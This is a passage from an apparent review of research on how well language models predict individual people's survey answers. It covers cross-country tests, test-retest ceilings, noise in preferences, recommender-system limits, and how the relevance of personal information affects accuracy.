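The objection is stronger when a model does well without those answers. Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model, which combined many decision trees, on other participants' answers to each target question. It matched 72.6 percent of a person's answers using their demographics and their answers to other survey questions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 percent without training on the target questions, although it also had the interviews. Not needing that training is an advantage for a new question,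 because the conventional model can't make a prediction until enough people have answered.

### Tests in other countries

The participants in the studies above all lived in the United States. Jia and colleagues used Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. They tested three models on samples of 500 people, with questions from recurring questionnaires about topics such as health, family, work and politics. Without personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of a person's answers on average. Background variables raised this to 50.7 percent. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the earlier answers most relevant to the question, raised it to 53.1 percent. The best result from any model was 53.6 percent.

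The same information had a much larger effect on the distributions. For GPT-5.4, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answers, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.530 to 0.306. Part of this improvement is probably easy to achieve. Without a persona, the model received the same prompt 500 times, so there was little to make its answers vary. Different prompts for different people would add variation even if the model assigned many of the answers to the wrong people.

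The Dutch predictions were least accurate for questions on which people disagreed and for people with unusual answers. The team also grouped people with similar answers into clusters, first using the real answers and then the simulated ones, and the two sets of clusters barely matched. Simulated answers can therefore look right question by question without correctly showing which people resemble one another.

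The German results in *Synthetic Personalities* are the strongest evidence that models can predict a person's answers more accurately. The study used 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and three open-weight models that can run on a single graphics processor. In the most detailed condition, the models received up to 766 of a person's answers and predicted 183 others. Qwen 3 had the highest average per-item correlation, 0.590, about three times as high as in the Columbia study. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a model with this correlation would put two people in the right order about 70 percent of the time.

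Qwen 3's answers also varied about as much as people's did, averaged over all the conditions. If predictions had a correlation of 0.590 and as much spread as people's answers, and the model got the item means right, the squared error would be 0.82 times the item-mean baseline's. The study doesn't make that comparison directly, but it does compare Qwen 3 with and without personal information. The full set of answers raised the model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, whereas the full record in the Columbia study raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

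The questions probably explain much of the difference. About 43 percent of the held-out questions were about work, income or housing, and another 22 percent were about migration and integration. Only 3.8 percent were about attitudes, values and personality. The researchers assigned questions at random either to the persona or to the test, so the persona could easily include questions closely related to those in the test. A model that has someone's occupation, working hours and household size can estimate their income well, but this is little evidence that it can predict a preference. The persona and the test also came from the same year's survey, while the Columbia study asked people new questions later.

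*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested predictions made from a short profile. It gave models 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, including their age, position and sector. The models then predicted each employee's answers to 68 questions about job performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. Forty-seven of the models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote out their answers. Another 14 were "decision models", which came out in the fall of 2026 and return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text.

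For each question, the researchers calculated how well the predictions ranked people. The average correlation was 0.10 to 0.20 for the models that write answers and 0.10 to 0.19 for the decision models. A simple regression that used the same 11 facts and was trained on 163 other employees reached 0.15. The language models' general knowledge of people therefore gave them little or no advantage over a standard method trained on a small sample.

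The researchers then scored the decision models' probabilities as forecasts, penalizing probability placed far from the person's actual answer. Averaged over the 100 people, the probabilities were fairly close to the human distribution. But as forecasts for individuals, all 14 models scored 6 to 55 percent worse than the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees. Even the regression improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 percent. A larger training sample might have produced a better regression, but the result suggests that the 11 facts contain little information about how someone answers these questions, in which case no model could have done much better with them.

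### Why some answers are easier to predict

Models predict a person's answers best when the questions are closely related to the information they already have about that person. The interviews by Park and colleagues covered people's lives and social views, and the General Social Survey covers many of the same subjects. The interviews were most useful for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers were most useful for questions about attitudes. Neither improved predictions of people's choices in the economic games, although those choices were fairly consistent.

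The twin data show a similar pattern. Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 predictions captured far more of people's individual answers on ten questions about government policies than on most other questions. The twins' records included party and ideology, which are relevant to policy, but consisted mostly of personality, cognitive and economic tests. Those tests may be of little use for predicting whether someone would buy a certain product or share a certain article.

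More personal text does not reliably improve predictions if it has little to do with the question. In the Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues, giving the models a user's posts did not consistently improve their predictions of the user's answers to personality questions. Those models are several generations old, but the newer models in the Lithuanian study also did poorly when the profile was only loosely related to the questions.

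This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, measures and countries, and none varied only the relevance of the information. Claude Opus 5.5 might have done better than GPT-4.1 on the Columbia questions, and GPT-4.1 might have done well on the German ones. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on both sets of questions.

### How good are predictions for groups?

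Language models predict groups' answers better than individuals' answers. Across 133 outcomes in the Columbia study, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.774 between the average answers of the twins and those of people. The squared correlation was 60 percent for these averages and 4.4 percent for individual deviations. The model was therefore much better at predicting which questions would get high answers than which people would give them.

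But averages can be highly correlated and still be inaccurate. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations for a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Some errors are large enough to change a poll's conclusion. In the data from Toubia and colleagues, about 45 percent of people supported more deportations of those staying in the United States illegally, compared with 26 percent of their twins.

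Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, provide a broader test of group predictions. They combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. They then asked 45 models to predict how the answers of a whole population, or of a group within it, would be distributed. The basic formula for the score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − *D*(human, predicted) / *D*(human, equal shares)),

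where *D* is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make two distributions identical. A perfect prediction scores 100. A model scores 0 if it is no closer to the human answers than a prediction that gives every option an equal share.

Suppose 70 percent of people say yes to a question and 30 percent say no. A prediction of equal shares is off by 20 percentage points and scores 0. A prediction of 60 percent yes is off by half as much, so it scores 50. The best model in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 on average, which in this example would correspond to a prediction of about 58 percent yes. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

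Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from 2025, and the best current models may well score higher, because larger models generally did better on the benchmark. Using more computation when answering did not help. The training that turns a language model into an assistant improved predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions where opinions are divided. The models had particular difficulty with groups defined by religion or ideology.

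## How much of a person's answer could any model predict?

A prediction of someone's answer can fail for three reasons. First, people are sometimes inconsistent. If Ana rates short replies 7 in March and 5 in April, a fixed profile of her cannot predict both ratings correctly. Second, the available information may be irrelevant to the question, as when a model has only Ana's age and income to predict whether she likes jokes. Third, a model may fail to use relevant information it has. Better data can supply missing information and a better model can use it, but inconsistency limits every predictor. Researchers can measure inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions again.

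### Signal and noise in repeated answers

Toubia and colleagues first asked the 88 repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 in survey waves that began between January 29 and February 11, 2025, and began repeating them on February 25. Participants saw the same version of each experimental question both times, so a change in wording cannot explain a change in their answers. Ahn and colleagues analyzed the 49 questions with ordered answers on a fixed scale and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The median gap between a person's two answers was about four weeks.

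They then split each deviation from the item mean into three parts:

deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

The person signal is the stable part of someone's average deviation across all items. The person-by-item signal is the remaining stable deviation, which is specific to one person on one item. Noise is whatever changes between occasions. Suppose Hana rates four statements about an assistant twice, with the following deviations.

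| | "Ask before acting" | "Give sources" | "Use bullet points" | "Suggest next steps" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second occasion | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Average of the two | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Average minus 1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Hana's average deviation is +1 both times, so she tends to rate slightly higher than other people. Subtracting 1 from the average of her two answers leaves an estimate of her person-by-item signal, which shows that she particularly dislikes bullet points. The changes in her first and last ratings are noise. We can't separate the parts exactly from one person's two answers, because their average still contains some noise, so Ahn and colleagues estimated how much each part varies across all the participants.

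Their estimate depends on what makes two answers alike. Let *s* be the stable signal in a deviation, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the noise on the two occasions. If the noise is unrelated to the signal and to the noise on the other occasion, the covariance of the two deviations is

Cov(*s* + *e*₁, *s* + *e*₂) = Var(*s*).

Dividing this by the total variance of a deviation gives the correlation between the two answers, called the retest correlation. The retest correlation therefore equals the stable share of the variance and does not need to be squared. In Twin-2K-500 it was 0.612, which gives the following split.

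| Part of a deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two signals add up to 61.2 percent, which is the test-retest ceiling, the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could reach on these questions. The digital twins reached 5.28 percent, or about 9 percent of the ceiling, so most of what they missed was stable signal.

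The variances also give the typical error, defined as the square root of the average squared error, in points on the 100-point scale. A predictor that gives everyone the item mean is off by about 26 points. A perfect predictor of the stable signal, which is the ceiling, would still be off by about 16. The twins' predictions would be off by about 25, even after the best possible rescaling.

Ahn and colleagues compared the twins' predictions with the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never received. The earlier answer recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, while the twins recovered 10 percent. For the person signal, the figures were 88 and 32 percent. The earlier answer does not recover all of either signal because it is itself noisy.

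The person signal is less than an eighth the size of the person-by-item signal, so knowing that Hana generally gives high ratings would explain little of what is stable about her. Her opinions on different items could still be related. For example, conservatives support some policies more than liberals do and others less, so the two groups' average support across all policies could be the same. Ideology would then appear only in the person-by-item signal, even though knowing a person's ideology would help predict many of their answers.

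### The highest possible correlation

Noise in people's answers lowers the correlation between those answers and any prediction of them. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. If *r*<sub>signal</sub> is the correlation between the predictions and the stable signal, the correlation with a single answer is

*r*<sub>answer</sub> = *r*<sub>signal</sub> × √(retest correlation).

A perfect predictor of the stable signal has an *r*<sub>signal</sub> of 1 and a correlation with a single answer of √0.612, or about 0.78. No predictor can do better. The twins' de-meaned R² of 5.28 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. Dividing this by 0.78 to correct for attenuation gives a correlation of about 0.29 between the twins' predictions and the stable signal.

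The last column of the next table shows how often each predictor would correctly rank two randomly chosen people's answers to a question. The calculation uses the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier examples.

| Predictor | Correlation with a single answer | Two people in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.23 | 57% |
| Person's own earlier answer | 0.61 | 71% |
| Perfect predictor of the stable signal | 0.78 | 79% |

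A model could therefore predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, even when accuracy is measured by exact matches. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two answers from the same person then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer is right 90 percent of the time. People's agreement with themselves is a useful benchmark for a simulation's accuracy, but a model can exceed it.

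Park and colleagues applied the correction to their simulations, which were based on interviews and survey answers. On questions with ordered answers, the simulations' answers correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, and people's own answers correlated at 0.76 on retest. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the simulations raised the 0.64 to 0.74. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulations accounted for roughly half of the stable variation in people's answers, far more than the twins did. The comparison with the twins is only approximate, because Park's team estimated correlations on a continuous scale assumed to underlie the answer options, which usually makes them higher.

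The corrected correlation of 0.74 is not comparable to the retest correlation of 0.76, because the correction is meant to remove noise, and the retest correlation includes the noise in both of a person's answers. A perfect predictor would have a corrected correlation of 1.

The ceiling also rises when the target is an average of several answers, because some of the noise cancels out. If *r* is the retest correlation, the stable share of the variance in an average of *k* answers is

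*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With a retest correlation of 0.612, averaging four answers from the same person raises the stable share of the variance from 61 to 86 percent, and the highest correlation a model could reach from 0.78 to 0.93. Assistants often need to know what a user generally wants, and testing a model against single answers understates how well it could predict that.

### What the ceiling assumes

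The ceiling assumes that predictions are unrelated to the noise. That is reasonable for the twins, because their personas contain only information from the earlier waves, but less so for an assistant in the middle of a conversation. If Hana wants a short reply because she is in a hurry today, a survey analysis would count her unusual answer as noise, but an assistant could notice the hurry and predict her answer. The ceiling applies to predictions from a stored profile, and predictions that also use current information could sometimes exceed it.

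The estimate also assumes that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, this assumption fails and the ceiling looks too high. A longer gap makes remembering less likely but gives people more time to change their minds, and those changes count as noise in the analysis. Four weeks is a compromise between these problems.

Stable answers can reflect habits as well as preferences. Someone who habitually chooses the high end of a scale will do so both times they are asked, so the habit counts as person signal. A model could improve its score by predicting this habit without learning anything about what the person wants.

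The ceiling is an average over a particular set of questions. In one task, participants rated their own support for ten policies and estimated how many other Americans supported each one. Ahn and colleagues analyzed these ratings and estimates separately from the other 29 questions. The table's last two columns are percentages of the total variance in deviations.

| Questions | Test-retest ceiling | Highest possible correlation | Person-by-item signal | Amount the twins recovered |
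|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 75% | 0.86 | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Estimated public support | 53% | 0.73 | 33.9% | 1.5% |
| Other questions | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 0.4% |

People were more consistent about their own policy views than about the other 29 questions, but not by nearly enough to explain the twins' results. Inconsistency cannot be the main reason the twins failed on those 29, because about half of the variance there was person-by-item signal and the twins recovered less than a hundredth of it.

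The Columbia study asked each question only once, so nobody can calculate its ceiling directly. Ahn and colleagues assumed it was 61.2 percent there too. Their conclusion does not depend heavily on this assumption, because even if the ceiling were only 30 percent, the twins' de-meaned R² of 4.44 percent would be about 15 percent of it.

### Missing information and unused information

Ahn and colleagues also tested how much a conventional statistical method could learn from the records behind the twins' personas. For each target question, they trained a regression on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' deviations. Its de-meaned R² was 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. In the Columbia study, the figures were 9.00 and 4.44 percent.

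The records therefore contained relevant information that the language model did not use. The comparison favors the regression, because it learned from other participants how each part of the record relates to the target question, while the language model had to infer this from general knowledge. The regression's result still shows how well the records can predict answers, and it allows a rough division of the variance in Twin-2K-500.

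| Part of the variance in deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained by the language model | 5.3% |
| Additional amount explained by the regression | 10.1% |
| Stable, but explained by neither | 45.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The 45.8 percent is the most that missing information could account for, assuming the language model had no useful information that the regression missed. A better method might extract more information from the same records, which would lower this share and raise the share attributed to unused information.

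Park and colleagues also found evidence of both problems. They trained an open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the target questions. Given only a person's demographic facts, the trained model matched 62.2 percent of that person's answers, 2.9 points more than the most common answer did. Demographic facts evidently contain little information about these answers, even for a model trained to use them. Given interviews and survey answers, the model matched 75.2 percent with the training and 69.0 percent without it. Some of that gain may come from learning which answers are common, but the rest suggests that the untrained model did not fully use the information it was given.

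### Why people change their answers

A retest correlation measures how consistent people's answers are, but doesn't explain why they change. Political scientists have argued about the reasons since the 1960s. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions at two-year intervals, only about 13 in 20 stayed on the same side of a typical issue, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many people had no real opinion on these issues and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

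Others objected that unstable answers do not prove the absence of an opinion. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalyzed surveys from 1956 to 1960 and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes on policy. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people have stable opinions but struggle to work out exactly what survey questions mean because the questions are vague. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) summarizes the dispute as whether unstable answers come from vague minds, as Converse thought, or from vague questions, as Achen did.

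Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation, that people hold conflicting ideas about an issue and give different answers depending on which idea comes to mind. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. Sartori thought that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He could not decide how much weight to give each concern.

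Zaller and Feldman looked for such conflicts in a larger sample, using telephone interviews from May and June 1987. Interviewers asked people about three policy issues and had them describe what came to mind. On an average issue, about 40 percent of people raised points on both sides in a single interview, and about two-thirds did across the two interviews. Most people also had something relevant to say about each issue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they answered at random.

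Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, developed this explanation into a general model. They assumed that most people do not have ready-made opinions as specific as the typical survey question. Instead, people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment.

The two explanations can fit the same retest data and still imply different limits on accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question twice, and that yes and no are equally common. In a simple version of Converse's explanation, 60 percent of people have a fixed opinion and 40 percent flip a coin. A perfect model could predict everyone with a fixed opinion and half of the coin flippers, so it would be right 80 percent of the time. In a simple version of Zaller and Feldman's explanation, each person answers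 according to one of their ideas, drawn at random, and about 89 percent of each person's ideas favor the same side. A perfect model would predict the side each person leans toward and be right about 89 percent of the time. The ceiling on R² is 60 percent in both cases.

Many psychologists hold a broader version of this view, that people often construct a preference when asked instead of retrieving one they already have. Evidence comes from experiments in which the wording of a choice changes the answer. In one, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease. More people chose the safer program when the outcomes were described as lives saved than when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Twin-2K-500 includes a version of this problem.

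A constructed preference can still be predictable, because someone who starts from the same values and reads the same question will often reach the same answer again. The retest correlation of 0.612 shows considerable consistency, but participants saw identical wording both times. Answers could be less consistent when the same choice is described differently, so a model may need information about the question's wording as well as the person answering it.

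### Error or real change?

Asking people the same question three times can help distinguish real changes of mind from noisy answers, which asking twice cannot do. If people's opinions are stable and their answers are noisy, the first and third answers should be as similar as the first and second, but if their opinions gradually change, the first and third should be less similar.

Let *r*₁₂, *r*₂₃ and *r*₁₃ be the correlations between the three answers. If the amount of noise stays the same and each change in opinion depends only on the person's current opinion, the stable share of the variance on a single occasion is

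*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃.

Suppose *r*₁₂ and *r*₂₃ are both 0.6. If *r*₁₃ is also 0.6, the formula gives 0.6, so 40 percent of the variance is noise and opinions have not changed. If *r*₁₃ is 0.36, the formula gives 1, so all the inconsistency comes from real changes in opinion.

In Converse's data, people's answers to the first survey predicted their answers four years later about as well as their answers to the second survey did, even though the second survey was two years closer. This suggests that gradual changes of opinion were not the main reason people's answers were inconsistent. But the questions were about policy in the 1950s, and preferences about an assistant could behave differently, since users may change what they want as they learn what it can do.

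Each person in Twin-2K-500 answered each question only twice, so some of the 38.8 percent that Ahn and colleagues count as noise may be real change. They estimated that general shifts in a person's answers, such as giving higher ratings overall the second time, accounted for only 1.3 of the 38.8 percentage points, so nearly all the inconsistency was specific to particular questions.

An assistant should treat noisy answers differently from changed preferences. If Hana's preferences are stable but her answers are noisy, averaging all her past answers gives the best estimate of what she wants. If her preferences have changed, the old answers make the estimate worse, and the assistant should give more weight to recent ones.

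### The magic barrier in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict how users will rate things such as films, encountered the same limit long before digital twins. They call it the magic barrier, a term that Herlocker and colleagues introduced in 2004. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by treating each rating as the user's expected rating of the film plus noise. The best possible system predicts the expected rating every time, so only the noise remains as error. Measured as the square root of the average squared error, the magic barrier is

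*B* = √(average variance of the noise).

By this definition, the magic barrier for the survey questions in Twin-2K-500 is about 16 points out of 100, the typical error a perfect predictor would still make. The barrier's size depends on the task, so the barriers for surveys and film ratings do not show how consistently people choose between AI responses. Said and Bellogín also count changes of taste as noise, which they say is for convenience.

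A study on the film site Moviepilot collected 6,299 pairs of old and new ratings from 306 users, who rerated films they had already rated. To estimate the barrier, the researchers took each pair and averaged the squared distances of the two ratings from their mean. This gives only half the unbiased estimate of the variance, because the mean comes from the same two ratings. If the ratings are 6 and 8, for example, the method gives 1, but the unbiased estimate is 2. The barrier is the square root of the average variance, so under the researchers' own model of noise, their method underestimates it by about 29 percent.

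The barrier also makes good systems hard to compare. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35 percent always gave a trailer the same rating. The researchers then compared three recommender systems, one of which made the best possible predictions for these users. Their ranking changed between rounds of ratings, and in some rounds another system beat the optimal one.

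Their formula shows how large such chance differences can be. If all ratings are equally noisy, the standard deviation of the barrier over repeated tests is about

*B* / √(2*N*),

where *N* is the number of ratings in the test. With 50 ratings, this is 10 percent of the barrier. A developer who tests two accurate systems on 50 ratings from a single user may therefore be unable to tell which is better, even if one of them is perfect.

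The ratings a system learns from are also noisy, but developers can reduce that noise by collecting more data. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again and used the new ratings to clean up the old ones, which made recommendations considerably more accurate. Because asking users to rate everything again is impractical, they also studied the gains from repeating only some ratings.

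## Does knowing more about a person improve the prediction?

Knowing more about a person usually improves the prediction, but by less than the amount of added information would suggest. In the Columbia study, several hundred survey answers improved predictions of individuals only about as much as 14 demographic facts did. Gains tend to be larger when the information is closely related to the item being predicted, so some recent methods select the relevant part of a person's history instead of collecting more of it.

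### From an empty persona to the full record

Ahn and colleagues calculated the de-meaned R² of the Columbia study's predictions for four amounts of information about each person and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word.

| Information about the person | De-meaned R², temperature zero | De-meaned R², default temperature |
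|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| 14 demographic facts | 2.19% | 2.21% |
| Short psychographic summary | 2.50% | 3.69% |
| Full record | 4.44% | 3.05% |

At temperature zero, the demographic facts added 2.09 points and the rest of the record added another 2.25. At the default temperature, a short summary of the person's psychological measures did better than the full record it came from. When the model was prompted to reason before answering, the full record did better than the summary at both temperatures. The full record's advantage over a summary is therefore small enough that a change of settings can reverse it.

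The extra answers also improved predictions of specific preferences less than the totals suggest. With demographic facts alone, the predictions recovered 3.11 points of the variance in deviations as person-by-item signal (a person's specific preferences) and none as person signal (how high the person's answers are in general). With the full record, they recovered 4.31 and 1.55 points, so more than half of the improvement was in person signal.

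### What a regression finds in the same records

The regression that outperformed the language model in both twin datasets was a ridge regression. It predicts a person's deviation on an item as a weighted sum of the entries in their record. If *d<sub>p</sub>* is person *p*'s deviation, *x<sub>pj</sub>* is entry *j* in their record and *β<sub>j</sub>* is its weight, the method chooses the weights that minimize

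Σ<sub>p</sub> (*d<sub>p</sub>* − Σ<sub>j</sub> *β<sub>j</sub>x<sub>pj</sub>*)² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *β<sub>j</sub>*².

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with hundreds of entries would give weight to patterns that occur in the training sample by chance.

In the Columbia study, a weighted sum of the entries in people's records had a de-meaned R² of 9.00 percent for people outside the training sample, about twice the language model's. A weighted sum ignores any effect that depends on a combination of entries, so the records may contain more information than it captured.

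Part of the 4.56-point gap may exist because the language model lacks information about how the record relates to the item, which a better prompt can't fix. Suppose people who dislike uncertainty prefer one of two room designs. The regression can detect this from several hundred other people's choices, but a model that has never received any choices between those rooms may have no way to infer it. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model failed to use 4.56 points' worth of available information.

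Peng and colleagues estimated how many people's answers it takes to learn these relations. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the full records of varying numbers of participants. It needed about 180 participants per outcome to match the twins' average per-item correlation, so the language model's general knowledge was about as useful as that much training data. With 650 participants, XGBoost's correlation was still below 0.29, and with demographic facts alone it never exceeded 0.18. The full records contain information that demographics lack, but even a method trained on the target question could not predict well from them.

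### Training a language model on human answers

Ahn and colleagues examined two fine-tuned models, and both became worse at predicting individuals. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. In principle, it could combine the advantages of both methods, because the model could learn from other people's answers and keep its general knowledge.

For the Columbia study, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original Twin-2K-500 questions, then used it to predict their answers in the 19 new studies. For Twin-2K-500 itself, the dataset's creators fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas.

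| | Columbia, before | Columbia, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, as a share of human spread | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between predicted and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

In the Columbia study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the predictions to 93 percent of the spread in people's answers, but the added variation mostly didn't match how individuals differed. The de-meaned R² after fine-tuning was 2.31 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. With that correlation and spread, the predictions would have about 1.6 times the squared error of the item-mean baseline, up from about 1.1 times before fine-tuning. Both error ratios assume correct item means, but the predicted means also became less accurate.

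Two models are not enough to show that fine-tuning always has this effect. Peng and colleagues noted that theirs followed instructions less well after fine-tuning, so the training may have damaged it in ways unrelated to predicting individuals. The model that Park and colleagues trained became more accurate, but it learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on.

The difference between familiar and new questions is clearest in the SocSci210 experiments. The dataset's developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the experiments in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes participants' actual answers more probable, while preference optimization trains the model to favor the actual answer over an alternative. Ahn and colleagues compared both versions with GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained on any of them.

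| Model | De-meaned R², experiments used in training | De-meaned R², 40 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no fine-tuning | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Both fine-tuned versions did much better than GPT-4o-mini on the experiments used in training, though some of that advantage may come from having trained on the same answers. The advantage disappeared on the new experiments. The models learned how people respond to particular questions, not a general method for telling people apart. Such training could help a company that asks every user the same questions, but it is likely to help an assistant less, because an assistant constantly receives requests nobody has made before.

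### Why relevance can matter more than quantity

Adding information has diminishing returns when the new information overlaps with the old. Suppose someone has given *k* earlier answers. Across people, each has a correlation of ρ with the answer to a new item and a correlation of *c* with each of the other earlier answers. The best weighted combination explains

*R*² = *k*ρ² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

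of the variance in the new answer. If ρ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, ten earlier answers explain 3.6 percent and 500 explain 5.0 percent. No number of such answers can explain more than ρ²/*c*, which is 5 percent. A single answer with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 percent. These figures also assume the best possible weights. A language model with no training on the item has to guess them, so weakly related answers can mislead it as well as inform it.

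The twins' results fit this account. On people's own support for policies, the twins recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal, about a third of the 38.8 points recovered from people's earlier answers to the same questions. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, the twins recovered 0.4 points, less than 2 percent of the 25.6 points recovered from earlier answers.

The accuracy of GPT-3's predictions for the American National Election Studies varied in the same way, although the model and the survey did not change. The predictions explained 21 percent of the variance in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, which strongly predict each other, but 5 percent in political interest and 0.05 percent in patriotism.

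However, a shared topic does not guarantee relevance. Peng and colleagues found unusually low correlations for the Columbia study's 12 political outcomes, such as whether the government should regulate pricing practices. Someone's party may reveal a lot about their views on immigration but little about their views on surcharges. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison can't distinguish missing information from a failure to use it, so relevance is a plausible but unproven explanation.

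Predictions can improve greatly when the record contains something relevant. In the Columbia study, predictions of how much people felt they lacked control improved from 0.105 to 0.555, though gains this large were rare. The records include 19 personality tests, some of which probably measure similar feelings, while age, income and party predict such feelings poorly.

Related answers helped more consistently in a European survey of people over 50. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen 3 14B either seven demographic facts about a person or roughly 175 of their answers on health, work, money and family. They removed only the target question and left closely related ones in. For comparison, they trained a random forest, another method based on decision trees, on other people's answers to each target question. The table shows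 how closely the predictions correlated with people's actual answers on the three numerical questions.

| Question | Demographic facts | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The additional answers helped the model distinguish people on all three questions. They helped least on life expectancy, where age and the other demographic facts are already informative. The random forest did best on all three questions, but the language model slightly outscored it on 4 of the 12 questions with answer categories, including self-rated health and memory. The forests were small, with 5 to 50 trees, so a stronger conventional method might have outscored the language model on those 4 as well.

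Two studies of interviews compared relevance and richness more directly. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) collected published interviews with 1,000 public figures and had GPT-4.1 answer questions from later interviews as those people. GPT-4o rated how closely each answer matched the real one on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.46 when GPT-4.1 was given the ten most relevant earlier answers, compared with 3.38 when it was given 100 chosen at random. Giving it 100 relevant answers raised the average only to 3.52. More material helped with facts, and GPT-4.1 did best on multiple-choice questions about what the person had said when it was given 1,000 earlier answers.

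The ratings differ little, and the study has no baseline without information about the person. Even the simplest prompt, which scored 3.27, included the person's name, and a language model already has information about many public figures from its training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to select answers than about how much information about the person improves the prediction.

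*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tested whether richer interviews with ordinary consumers improve digital twins, which simulate individual people. Adding an interview transcript to a demographic persona could improve predictions of how people would respond to marketing. AI-moderated interviews produced richer material than static ones, but the researchers found no evidence that this made the twins more accurate.

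### Selecting and reorganizing a person's history

If irrelevant material is part of the problem, removing it should help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested this on the 40 questions in Twin-2K-500 that ask whether someone would buy a product at a given price. A language model read some of these questions without the answers and proposed six traits that might affect the decisions. The researchers then picked out each person's survey answers related to those traits and kept a trait only if adding its evidence improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products.

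The method kept two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which together used seven survey answers. It also produced a written rule for when each trait should matter. For example, a taste for distinctive brands should count against a product only if its brand is mainstream.

The researchers then tested the method on 30 other people and 20 other products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, so the researchers scored the predictions against each set of answers. GPT-5.4-nano was right 57.3 and 55.8 percent of the time with the full survey transcript, and 62.3 and 62.6 percent with the seven answers and the rule. The larger GPT-5.4 reached only 60.5 and 60.8 percent with the full transcript. Participants' two sets of answers matched each other 85 percent of the time.

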